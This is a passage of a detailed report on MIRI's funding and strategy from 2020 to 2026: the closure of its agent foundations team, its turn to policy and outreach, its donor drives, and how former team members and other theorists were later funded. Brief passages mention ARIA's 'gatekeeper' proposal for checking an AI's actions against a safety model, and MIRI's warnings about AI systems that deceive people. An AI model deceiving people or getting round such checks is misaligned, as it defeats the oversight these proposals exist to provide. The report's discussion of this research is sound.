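| 2020 | 7.72 | 9.56 | 1.2 | Main project largely fails |
| 2021 | 6.81 | 29.61 | 4.3 | Leaders look for a new plan |
| 2022 | 5.33 | 23.76 | 4.5 | Still looking; agent foundations stays the same size |
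| 2023 | 6.88 | 19.66 | 2.9 | Policy and communications take priority |
| 2024 | 6.51 | 15.24 | 2.3 | Agent foundations team leaves |

Between 2020 and 2022 MIRI's spending fell by 31 per cent while its net assets grew to two and a half times their earlier level. The anonymous donor who gave MIRI its largest gift in 2021 had limited how fast MIRI could spend it, but MIRI had plenty of other money.

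MIRI had no research that its leaders wanted to expand. In 2021 and 2022 they looked for better plans, debated with other researchers and wrote up their views. MIRI also helped set up shared offices for other groups, including the AI safety lab Redwood Research, and often sent researchers and engineers there who did not fit its own unusual projects. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out of the situation "through hard work alone".

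The public reaction to ChatGPT gave MIRI's leaders a little more hope for politics. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs, and the article was the most visited page on the magazine's site for a week. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, attended a US Senate forum on AI at which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, asked the guests how likely they thought doomsday was. MIRI had not expected the public or politicians to take the danger so seriously. It began hiring for communications and policy, and its spending rose again.

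### Why the leaders gave up on the team

In January 2024 MIRI gave no sign that it would close the team. Bourgon's strategy update ranked research below policy and communications, but said that MIRI was continuing its alignment programmes and expanding the research team. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) again mentioned its support for various technical programmes. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), dated 14 June, then announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to work independently.

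Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the discussions leading to this decision had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. MIRI therefore got less of the mathematics it was still paying for, and its leaders were probably already debating the team's future when the April newsletter came out.

Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI. According to MIRI, rapid AI progress had made both men increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, and they had turned to other priorities. MIRI had no complaint about the quality of the mathematics and thanked the team for "stellar work".

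Research like this needs time, because someone has to find the theory before developers can build systems that use it. In autumn 2023 MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most thinking. Their median answer was nine years and their average was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. Open Philanthropy's advisers had agreed in 2016 that agent foundations was especially unlikely to help if AI transformed society within 20 years, and most of MIRI's own researchers now expected such AI well within that time. The advisers had preferred research on machine learning systems, but Soares and Yudkowsky had little hope for that either.

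Both also had a more basic objection, which was that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt to solve alignment, the problem of giving advanced AI the right goals. They wanted humanity to stop building more capable AI and find ways to make people smarter, for example by running copies of human brains on computers. The smarter people could then work on alignment. Someone who believes this has less reason to fund mathematics now, even if a ban on advanced AI would give the mathematicians several more decades.

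Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed with the new strategy in a note to the January update. She thought MIRI had more to offer in the longer run through research than through communications. She wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theory for safety standards, and to hire more people to run experiments. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus before they closed it, but they did not say what focus they had in mind or why they rejected the idea.

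Money may have made the decision to close the team slightly easier. Suppose the team cost $1.5 million a year, the low end of the rough estimate for 2020. If MIRI had kept it, MIRI would have ended 2024 with about $14.5 million and spent about $9.2 million in 2025. Its reserves would have covered 19 months instead of 24, short of its target of at least two years. But MIRI could have asked donors for the difference. It had planned a formal fundraising drive for 2024 and called it off because it had enough money (MIRI 2024).

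### The offer MIRI decided not to make

MIRI's leaders also considered making the team an independent group, with MIRI as its fiscal sponsor. The group would have had its own restricted funding, as AI Impacts did, so MIRI would not have paid for the research from its reserves. The leaders decided that "parting ways made the most sense" without explaining why, but cost can hardly have been the main reason.

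One reader on LessWrong was surprised that MIRI closed the team. The reader reasoned that if MIRI wanted governments to halt AI development, it presumably wanted people to use the extra time well, and so should want to sponsor research on problems that someone would have to solve. Even if smarter people were to finish the job, they would benefit from having as much earlier work as possible. Another reader argued that the value of a delay is its length multiplied by the speed of alignment research, so even a long delay is worth nothing if nobody does useful research.

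A MIRI employee replied that the leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee thought it did more good than harm. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. It was open to projects that would be valuable if governments halted AI development, and to others that would be valuable even without a halt. The reply explains why MIRI stopped paying for the team, but not why it wouldn't hold money that other people gave for the same work.

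The objection is strongest if a halt would last a long time. Half of the researchers expected AI of this kind to take at least nine years, and MIRI was campaigning for an agreement that would make it take much longer. Slow, basic research is most useful in the future MIRI was trying to bring about. Soares and Yudkowsky could answer that a halt was unlikely and that MIRI should put all its effort into achieving one, but an independent group with its own money would have taken little away from that effort.

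Other readers thought the split might be good for the research. One had drafted an open letter against it, arguing that future AI systems might speed up research and that people who understood the theory well should be ready to direct them. After talking to the team, the reader decided not to publish the letter. A separate organisation could raise its own money and choose its own problems, and its members would not be working under leaders who doubted the value of their work. Another reader pointed out that MIRI could now take more controversial positions without putting off funders who liked the mathematics but disliked MIRI's politics.

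These advantages depended on the researchers finding money and someone to run the new organisation. By the time of the announcement they had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda, and Demski still had no funding in August. MIRI later became a fiscal sponsor of Sam Eisenstat's research programme, so it cannot have objected in principle to sponsoring former team members.

### Would donors pay for the new work?

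In December 2024, MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). Most of this was in stocks and bonds, which had done well. But MIRI did not know how many of its 2019 research donors would also fund communications and policy. It thought the new work might be easier to fund, because "we're nowhere near ready, so we shouldn't build it" is a much simpler argument than the case for a theory of ideal reasoning. If donors disagreed, MIRI would have to cut its plans drastically.

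MIRI had little new work to show yet. A reader of the update found two papers on AI governance and four media appearances by Yudkowsky, and asked whether that was the whole year's output. A member of MIRI's communications staff said there was more, but admitted the public output had been "quite small". MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and training people for the new teams.

By the next December, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares, had reached seventh place on *The New York Times*'s nonfiction bestseller list. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, so it did not directly help MIRI's finances.

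MIRI then held its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026 and wanted two years of spending, $16 million, in reserve. It expected to end 2025 with $10 million, so it set a target of $6 million. This would take $4.4 million from donors, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund matching the first $1.6 million. Raising $10 million, its second target, would let MIRI hire faster and try more projects.

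Almost none of MIRI's 2026 budget was for mathematics. It included $3.2 million for outreach, $2.6 million for operations and $2.3 million for research, but the research was largely on governance, such as how countries could verify compliance with an agreement to halt AI development. MIRI said it still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research by its own staff.

The drive started slowly. In *Alexander Mueller's Shortform* (2025), Mueller, who was looking for somewhere to donate, noticed that the total was only $547,024, about half of it matching money, and wondered why MIRI was not promoting the drive more widely. MIRI received $514,853 before Christmas Day and $1,287,584 from then on, including $582,427 on 31 December. At its first count in January, donations came to just over $1.6 million, barely enough to claim the full match.

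The drive ended with $1,802,437 from about 350 donors, or $3.4 million with the match. MIRI called it its largest drive ever, which is true only if the match counts, because donors gave about $2.2 million in the December 2017 drive, excluding the poker players' matching money. MIRI thought falling cryptocurrency prices in late 2025 might have reduced donations.

Donors gave three times as much as in MIRI's previous drive, in 2019. The new purpose attracted about 195 new donors, who gave roughly $3,500 each and provided 38 per cent of the money. About 155 earlier donors gave again, averaging about $7,200 each, though MIRI did not say how many of them had originally given for the research.

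### A request for results and costs

During the drive, one reader asked MIRI to list its output and budget for the past several years. The reader wrote that secrecy might be acceptable to a few large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public. Even if MIRI considered some projects too dangerous to describe, the reader argued, it could give their general type, the hours spent on them and whether they were still going.

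A MIRI employee answered that secrecy was not the main reason there was no such list. MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in detail. Some donors are happy to fund this, and the employee said that those who want to know exactly what their money will buy should give MIRI less.

The reader pointed out that other charities also change projects often and still tell donors which ones worked. He or she asked how MIRI knew that a project had succeeded, which failures had been reasonable risks, and what past projects showed about the staff's ability to carry out the next plan.

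Speaking personally rather than officially, the employee then called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because it did a lot of good research and its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. The employee considered the book another clear success, and thought the large research project that MIRI abandoned in 2020 had been the right bet even though it produced essentially nothing. The employee added that smaller, clearer projects had worked more often than large, vague ones, and that MIRI's staff tended to ask whether something was worth doing and then look for the money.

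This reply was more candid than most replies to donors, but it included no costs and no test of success that an outsider could apply. MIRI's audited accounts divide its spending into broad categories such as research and outreach, so donors cannot use them to find out what a particular project cost. The employee's best example of good research came from a team MIRI had closed 18 months earlier. The example was some evidence that MIRI could choose good mathematicians, but it gave donors very little evidence about whether MIRI could change politicians' minds.

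Other readers doubted the message MIRI was asking them to spread. One complained that Yudkowsky had formed his views before deep learning took over the field, yet reached the same conclusions about the new systems. The employee replied that the argument had never depended on a particular design, because it would be very hard to give the right goals to any system capable enough to do what people most want from AI. The employee added that the opacity of deep learning made this even harder.

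A third reader accepted that powerful AI might be hard to make safe, but said MIRI was making the much stronger claim that building it would almost certainly kill everyone. The reader argued that an AI might be unsafe in some less deadly way, or make a deal with people instead of killing them, and that MIRI would need to show in detail how real systems work to rule out such cases. The employee maintained that the book's stronger claim was correct and that events had supported MIRI's warnings, such as those about AI systems that deceive people.

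### The gifts of 2026

The drive ended $2.6 million short of its target, and MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. In January a donor offered $2.9 million to complete the drive. MIRI's announcement did not name the donor, but its page of largest contributors lists a new Ethereum investor for 2026, who is almost certainly the same person. Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million.

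Only the anonymous gift of 2021 was larger than Moskovitz's. His gift was also larger than any single grant Open Philanthropy had made to MIRI with his and Cari Tuna's money, the largest of which was $7.7 million over two years. Those grants had supported MIRI when it worked mainly on research.

The gift was most likely personal. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* describes how Moskovitz and Tuna usually give through Good Ventures, which has no staff and works closely with Coefficient Giving. But MIRI thanked Moskovitz by name and mentioned neither organisation. On 30 April 2026 MIRI still put Open Philanthropy's total at $15.9 million, far too little to include both the earlier grants and this $10 million. Neither he nor MIRI appears to have said whether the money came from his own account or from another charitable fund he controls.

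He does not seem to have published a reason for it either. The best clue is a statement he gave to *The New York Times* in November 2026, when Anthropic, in which he and Tuna had invested early, went public. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces the statement. Moskovitz said AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. He and Tuna had moved their stake, by then worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it.

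These views fit a gift to an organisation that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI. But Moskovitz made the statement about ten months after the gift and did not mention MIRI in it. He was also asking companies to slow down, while MIRI wants governments to agree on a halt. In 2016 Open Philanthropy explained at length why it was giving MIRI $500,000, but other donors had no such explanation for this gift, which was 20 times as large.

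MIRI said the drive and the two gifts roughly tripled its reserves. By its own figures they rose slightly less, from an expected $10 million to about $26 million, enough for just over three years at the 2026 budget. MIRI said it could now hire more confidently and take on more ambitious plans.

MIRI still aimed most of its work later that year at politicians and the public. By October 2026 it had started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and was publishing policy memos. One memo collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China was willing to negotiate. None of MIRI's updates that autumn announced a new fundraising drive.

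In November MIRI and an agency called Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign with a film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026) doubted that the campaign would convince anyone new to the subject. The film appealed to viewers' fear of losing everything they love, but it did not define superintelligence or explain why superintelligence would kill people. Another reader replied that many people respond better when an emotional appeal comes before the arguments, and a third thought any advertising was better than none because having none suggested that few people cared.

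None of them had figures on how viewers responded. MIRI had told donors in its 2025 appeal that it needed to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments work.

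## Who paid for foundational research outside MIRI

The members of MIRI's agent foundations team lost their salaries when they left at the end of June 2024. One supporter, who had spent several weeks helping them look for a fiscal sponsor, commented on MIRI's announcement. The supporter expected an umbrella organisation to host them as individual researchers at first, and hoped they would later form a proper team. The former members whose funding is public raised it separately.

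### Abram Demski's search for a salary

In August 2024 Demski opened an account on Patreon, a website where supporters pay a creator every month. He preferred getting money from people who already valued his work to repeatedly justifying the work in grant applications. By December the account was bringing in about $2,000 a month.

Demski had also applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that summer. In *Understanding Trust*, a Manifund funding request he drafted in December, he reported that SFF had paid him a $10,000 speculation grant and then turned down his full application. LTFF had not yet given him a definite answer. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a single round in the second half of that year, so the round that rejected Demski was probably the one that awarded $103,000 to his former colleague Sam Eisenstat's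 research programme.

Demski wanted $144,000 for a year. He could earn at least $100 an hour elsewhere and asked for 60 per cent of that, or $124,800 for full-time work. Health insurance for himself and a dependent added $19,200. He thought he could manage on $100,000. He might have rented an office if he had received somewhat more than $144,000, because his desk took up half of his bedroom.

Before Demski published the request, a private donor agreed to give him $100,000. The two then spent about six months, and some money on lawyers, working out how to transfer it. They settled on Manifund, a charity that passes donations on to projects. A reader had suggested it to him in 2024 because Americans can deduct gifts made through it from their taxable income.

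In 2020 MIRI spent about $386,000 per researcher on its 20 researchers, including offices and administration. Demski's full request was 37 per cent of that, but he had to do much of the work of handling offices, lawyers and fundraising himself, while MIRI's staff had other people to do it.

Demski planned to spend most of the year on what he calls tiling, the question of when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep a given property, such as a safety rule. The agent has to trust its future self to keep using that property well. Updateless decision theory gives an easy result of this kind, but only for an agent that already knows exactly what its future self will do. Demski wanted a result that doesn't require this knowledge. People can trust a good chess program to win without predicting its moves, because they know its goal.

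Demski said he knew of nobody else from the earlier research on tiling who was still working on it. He didn't promise his donors a particular result or that he would keep working on tiling, but he estimated a 75 per cent chance that he would spend at least 60 per cent of his time on it. He promised to return part of the money if he took another job during the year.

In 2025 Demski took on four students through AI Safety Camp, a part-time training programme, and two of them co-authored a paper on tiling with him. The paper treats an agent rewriting itself as a special kind of action with known effects. In a second paper, Demski assumed that any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, much as falling off a ladder can change how a person thinks.

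By January 2026, Abram Demski had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was inviting donations for 2027, according to his *Understanding Trust project update* (2026). MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, did not accept him as a mentor for 2025 but accepted him for the summer of 2026. Its page *Abram Demski* lists him as a research scientist at the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE).

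Eisenstat has raised far more, including about $1.2 million through SFF. Demski attributed most of his optimism about the field to Eisenstat's new theory of how a mind organises what it knows into concepts.

Scott Garrabrant does not appear to have said publicly who pays him. He has continued to publish, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) includes a paper by him and colleagues among recent theoretical work.

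### SFF's awards to theorists

SFF has been the largest documented funder of agent foundations since the team left MIRI. The table shows its main 2025 awards for foundational theory, in thousands of dollars. The fourth column shows the part of each award that came from SFF's simulated average assessor.

| Recipient | Subject | Award | From the simulated assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems group | How many interacting agents behave together | 706 | 0 |
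| Sam Eisenstat's programme | Concepts and agency | 593 | 147 |
| John Wentworth | Whether different minds form the same concepts | 258 | 30 |
| AFFINE (two awards) | Agent foundations | 244 | 40 |
| David Lorell | Works with Wentworth | 230 | 40 |
| Topos Institute | Mathematics of how systems fit together | 220 | 2 |
| James Payor | How an agent can trust its successors | 202 | 63 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning agents | 140 | 22 |

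The Alignment of Complex Systems group and the Topos Institute work on a wider range of subjects. The other six recipients do work closer to that of MIRI's team, and their awards total $1.67 million. This is about 5 per cent of the $34.3 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in that round, and slightly more than it recommended for MIRI. It is also within the range that MIRI's own work on agent foundations probably cost in 2020, so the subject still had funding after losing its main employer.

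The simulated assessor gave these six about $342,000. This was nearly 10 per cent of the money it distributed and twice the share they received in the round as a whole, so the assessors as a group seem to have been fairly favourable towards agent foundations. The two broader groups, like MIRI, depended on a few enthusiasts, with the three assessors in the freedom track providing more than 95 per cent of each group's award.

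SFF published no reasons for these awards, so outsiders can't tell whether the assessors admired particular results or trusted the people. All of the awards were for general support. None of the six had to find matching donations, but the Alignment of Complex Systems group would receive $306,000 of its award only if it raised $204,000 from other donors by the end of 2025, because it had chosen an arrangement in which Jaan Tallinn would give $1.50 for each outside dollar.

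SFF had funded smaller efforts before. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* records $55,000 in 2023 for Orthogonal, a European group that set out to work on agent foundations. Two people from Orthogonal later joined AFFINE's core team.

### An LTFF grant for clearer questions

LTFF has explained its grants to theorists more fully. In 2021 it gave Alex Flint $80,000, about 8 per cent of the total for that grant round, for independent research on optimisation, knowledge and agency. Flint wanted to identify assumptions that AI researchers make without noticing, so that the researchers could decide whether to keep them.

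Oliver Habryka, who wrote this part of the report by Bergal and colleagues, considered Flint's work among the best by any independent researcher. He thought many problems in AI alignment still had not been clearly stated, and that Flint was good at reducing them to something more essential. Habryka also worried that researchers would replace the hard problems with easier ones, which bring quicker progress and therefore more prestige. He acknowledged that Flint's simplifications sometimes lost something important, but found even this useful because it showed where the important part was.

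LTFF was paying an outsider to do the kind of work that agent foundations involves. The money was largely for finding the right questions, which Soares had called the hardest part of MIRI's research.

### Public money for neighbouring mathematics

Government agencies did not fund MIRI's main work, but several have supported theorists working on related subjects. One example is the Topos Institute, which specialises in category theory, a branch of mathematics that can describe systems by how their parts connect. If an engineer models a power station and its controller separately, category theory can help establish what remains true when the two are joined.

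Topos Institute's *Supporters* lists grants from the US National Science Foundation, the defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force's research office. Topos's major private donors include Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Blake Borgeson, who also all gave to MIRI. The institute does not say how much each contributed. Category theory was already an established academic field, unlike agent foundations, so agencies could judge proposals in it more easily.

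Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has also supported the Topos Institute. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is based on the idea that a trusted "gatekeeper" could check a powerful AI system's proposed actions against a mathematical model of the world and a precise statement of what counts as safe, and allow only those it could show to be acceptable. ARIA sought theory that would help people write such models and statements. It did not ask for agent foundations by name, but the two subjects share the basic problem of how to describe the world in terms that both people and a very different mind can use.

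Some agent foundations work, such as Kosoy's, could qualify for public money. In 2024, ALTER, an Israeli charity that had been involved in work on infra-Bayesianism, was separating that work from its other activities and looking forward to ARIA's new funding (ALTER 2024). The next year, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* listed ARIA and the UK AI Security Institute among the funders of Kosoy's research agenda, along with SFF and Coefficient Giving. It estimated that about three people worked on the agenda full-time. SFF's 2025 award to CORAL would come to only about $47,000 for each of them, so the other funders probably mattered a good deal. Kosoy also listed the work on Manifund.

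Kosoy's approach builds on learning theory, an established part of computer science in which researchers prove how well a program can do with limited data. This probably made the approach easier for public funders to assess than most of MIRI's work.

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a £15 million programme offering grants of up to £1 million. The institute asked for work in learning theory, game theory and computational complexity theory, among other fields. Agent foundations was not listed, but theorists could still apply, as with ARIA.

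The institute also employs its own theorists. According to the review, five to ten people there and elsewhere are trying to prove that a safety method would work given enough good data, training time and computing power. "Logical Induction" offers a similar guarantee about what a reasoner's probabilities will do in the long run. Such a proof doesn't make any particular AI system safe, but a method that fails even with unlimited resources isn't worth building.

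One 2026 funding call came closer to explicitly covering foundational research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* offered grants of up to $300,000 or $1 million for research on large numbers of interacting AI agents. The foundation's list of topics, apparently for this call, includes the theoretical foundations of collective agency, such as formal definitions of when a group counts as an agent with its own goals.

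Garrabrant's Cartesian frames address a closely related question, because they let a team count as one agent or several. But the foundation wants definitions that people can apply to realistic settings, and MIRI's mathematicians usually left that step for later.

### Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. It listed 21 research areas, many of which involved experiments on language models. The theoretical questions it listed were mostly about trained networks, such as how to estimate the chance of a very rare but dangerous action, or why training favours some solutions over others.

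The call did not list agent foundations among its areas. An applicant might have proposed it as one of the "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence that the call invited, but would have had to argue that it fit. The choice of areas is consistent with Open Philanthropy's judgment in 2016, when its advisers thought research on existing kinds of AI system was more likely to help.

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving that November. It does not appear to have issued a call for agent foundations research under the new name, although the review's entry for Kosoy indicates that it was willing to fund some such research. Moskovitz's $435,000 towards Eisenstat's 2026 award is larger than any documented payment from Coefficient Giving for agent foundations since 2020, and it went through SFF's assessors rather than the staff of his own grantmaker.

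### How much money there was in 2025 and 2026

No total exists for these two years. SFF's 2025 awards to the six recipients closest to foundational research, Eisenstat's $500,000 in 2026, and Demski's $100,000 from a private donor add up to about $2.3 million. This excludes Patreon donations, whatever Garrabrant received, and Kosoy's funding from Coefficient Giving and the two British agencies.

It also excludes funding for any other theorists in the 2026 rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which planned to distribute $20–40 million through those rounds. The large public programmes don't help much with an estimate, because most of their money went to other subjects and nobody has published how much reached agent foundations. The review names no funder for agent foundations, even though SFF had supported several of the people the review lists.

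### Yearly grants for problems that take longer

MIRI's mathematicians had open-ended jobs, while independent researchers usually raise money for a fixed period. Demski's request covered one year, and he spent part of the previous year applying for grants and looking for jobs. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund said it often offered grantees, especially new ones, about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry. Demski had asked for 60 per cent. People with savings or few dependants can most easily accept these terms, whatever their ability.

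Renewals can also push researchers towards results they can show quickly. In 2021 LTFF gave Joe Collman his third grant, $35,000 to continue theoretical research on how people could use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems. Adam Gleave, the fund manager responsible, thought the work had significant potential but noted that it had so far produced little tangible output. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because the problems were risky and might take time, but warned that concrete output would count for more at any future renewal.

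Gleave's position was reasonable, since a fund can't keep paying forever based only on potential. But a researcher who reads such a warning has a reason to choose a problem that will lead to a paper within the year.

AFFINE's organisers made the same complaint about the whole field in Manifund's *AFFINE Event-Prep*, arguing that its incentives strongly discouraged open-ended research that outsiders find hard to follow. They had recently run a month-long seminar for thirty people in the Czech Republic, with Demski among the mentors, and wanted to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months while they prepared the next one. They received $10,000, according to Manifund. They had an interest in saying that funders undervalue such work, but Habryka had described much the same temptation from the funder's side.

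During the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee defended salaries by repeating a colleague's joke that wages are for people who can prove the value of an hour's work, and that the colleague, who could not, was on a salary instead (MIRI, 2025). A salary lets a mathematician spend months on an idea that does not work, but it also lets an organisation continue a failing project, as MIRI did with its private research until 2020.

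Short grants don't rule out important results. MIRI announced "Logical Induction" less than a year after Garrabrant became a full-time staff member, so a one-year grant could have covered the final stage of the work. But the paper built on several years of work by colleagues, including two papers that had not impressed Open Philanthropy's reviewers. If each of those colleagues had needed to win a new grant every year on the strength of such results, some might have left before Garrabrant arrived.

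Demski thought the biggest weakness of his project was its slow pace. Research this abstract often takes decades to become useful in practice, and he accepted that very capable AI might arrive first. He thought more researchers, especially very talented ones, could speed it up considerably, but his budget covered only himself.
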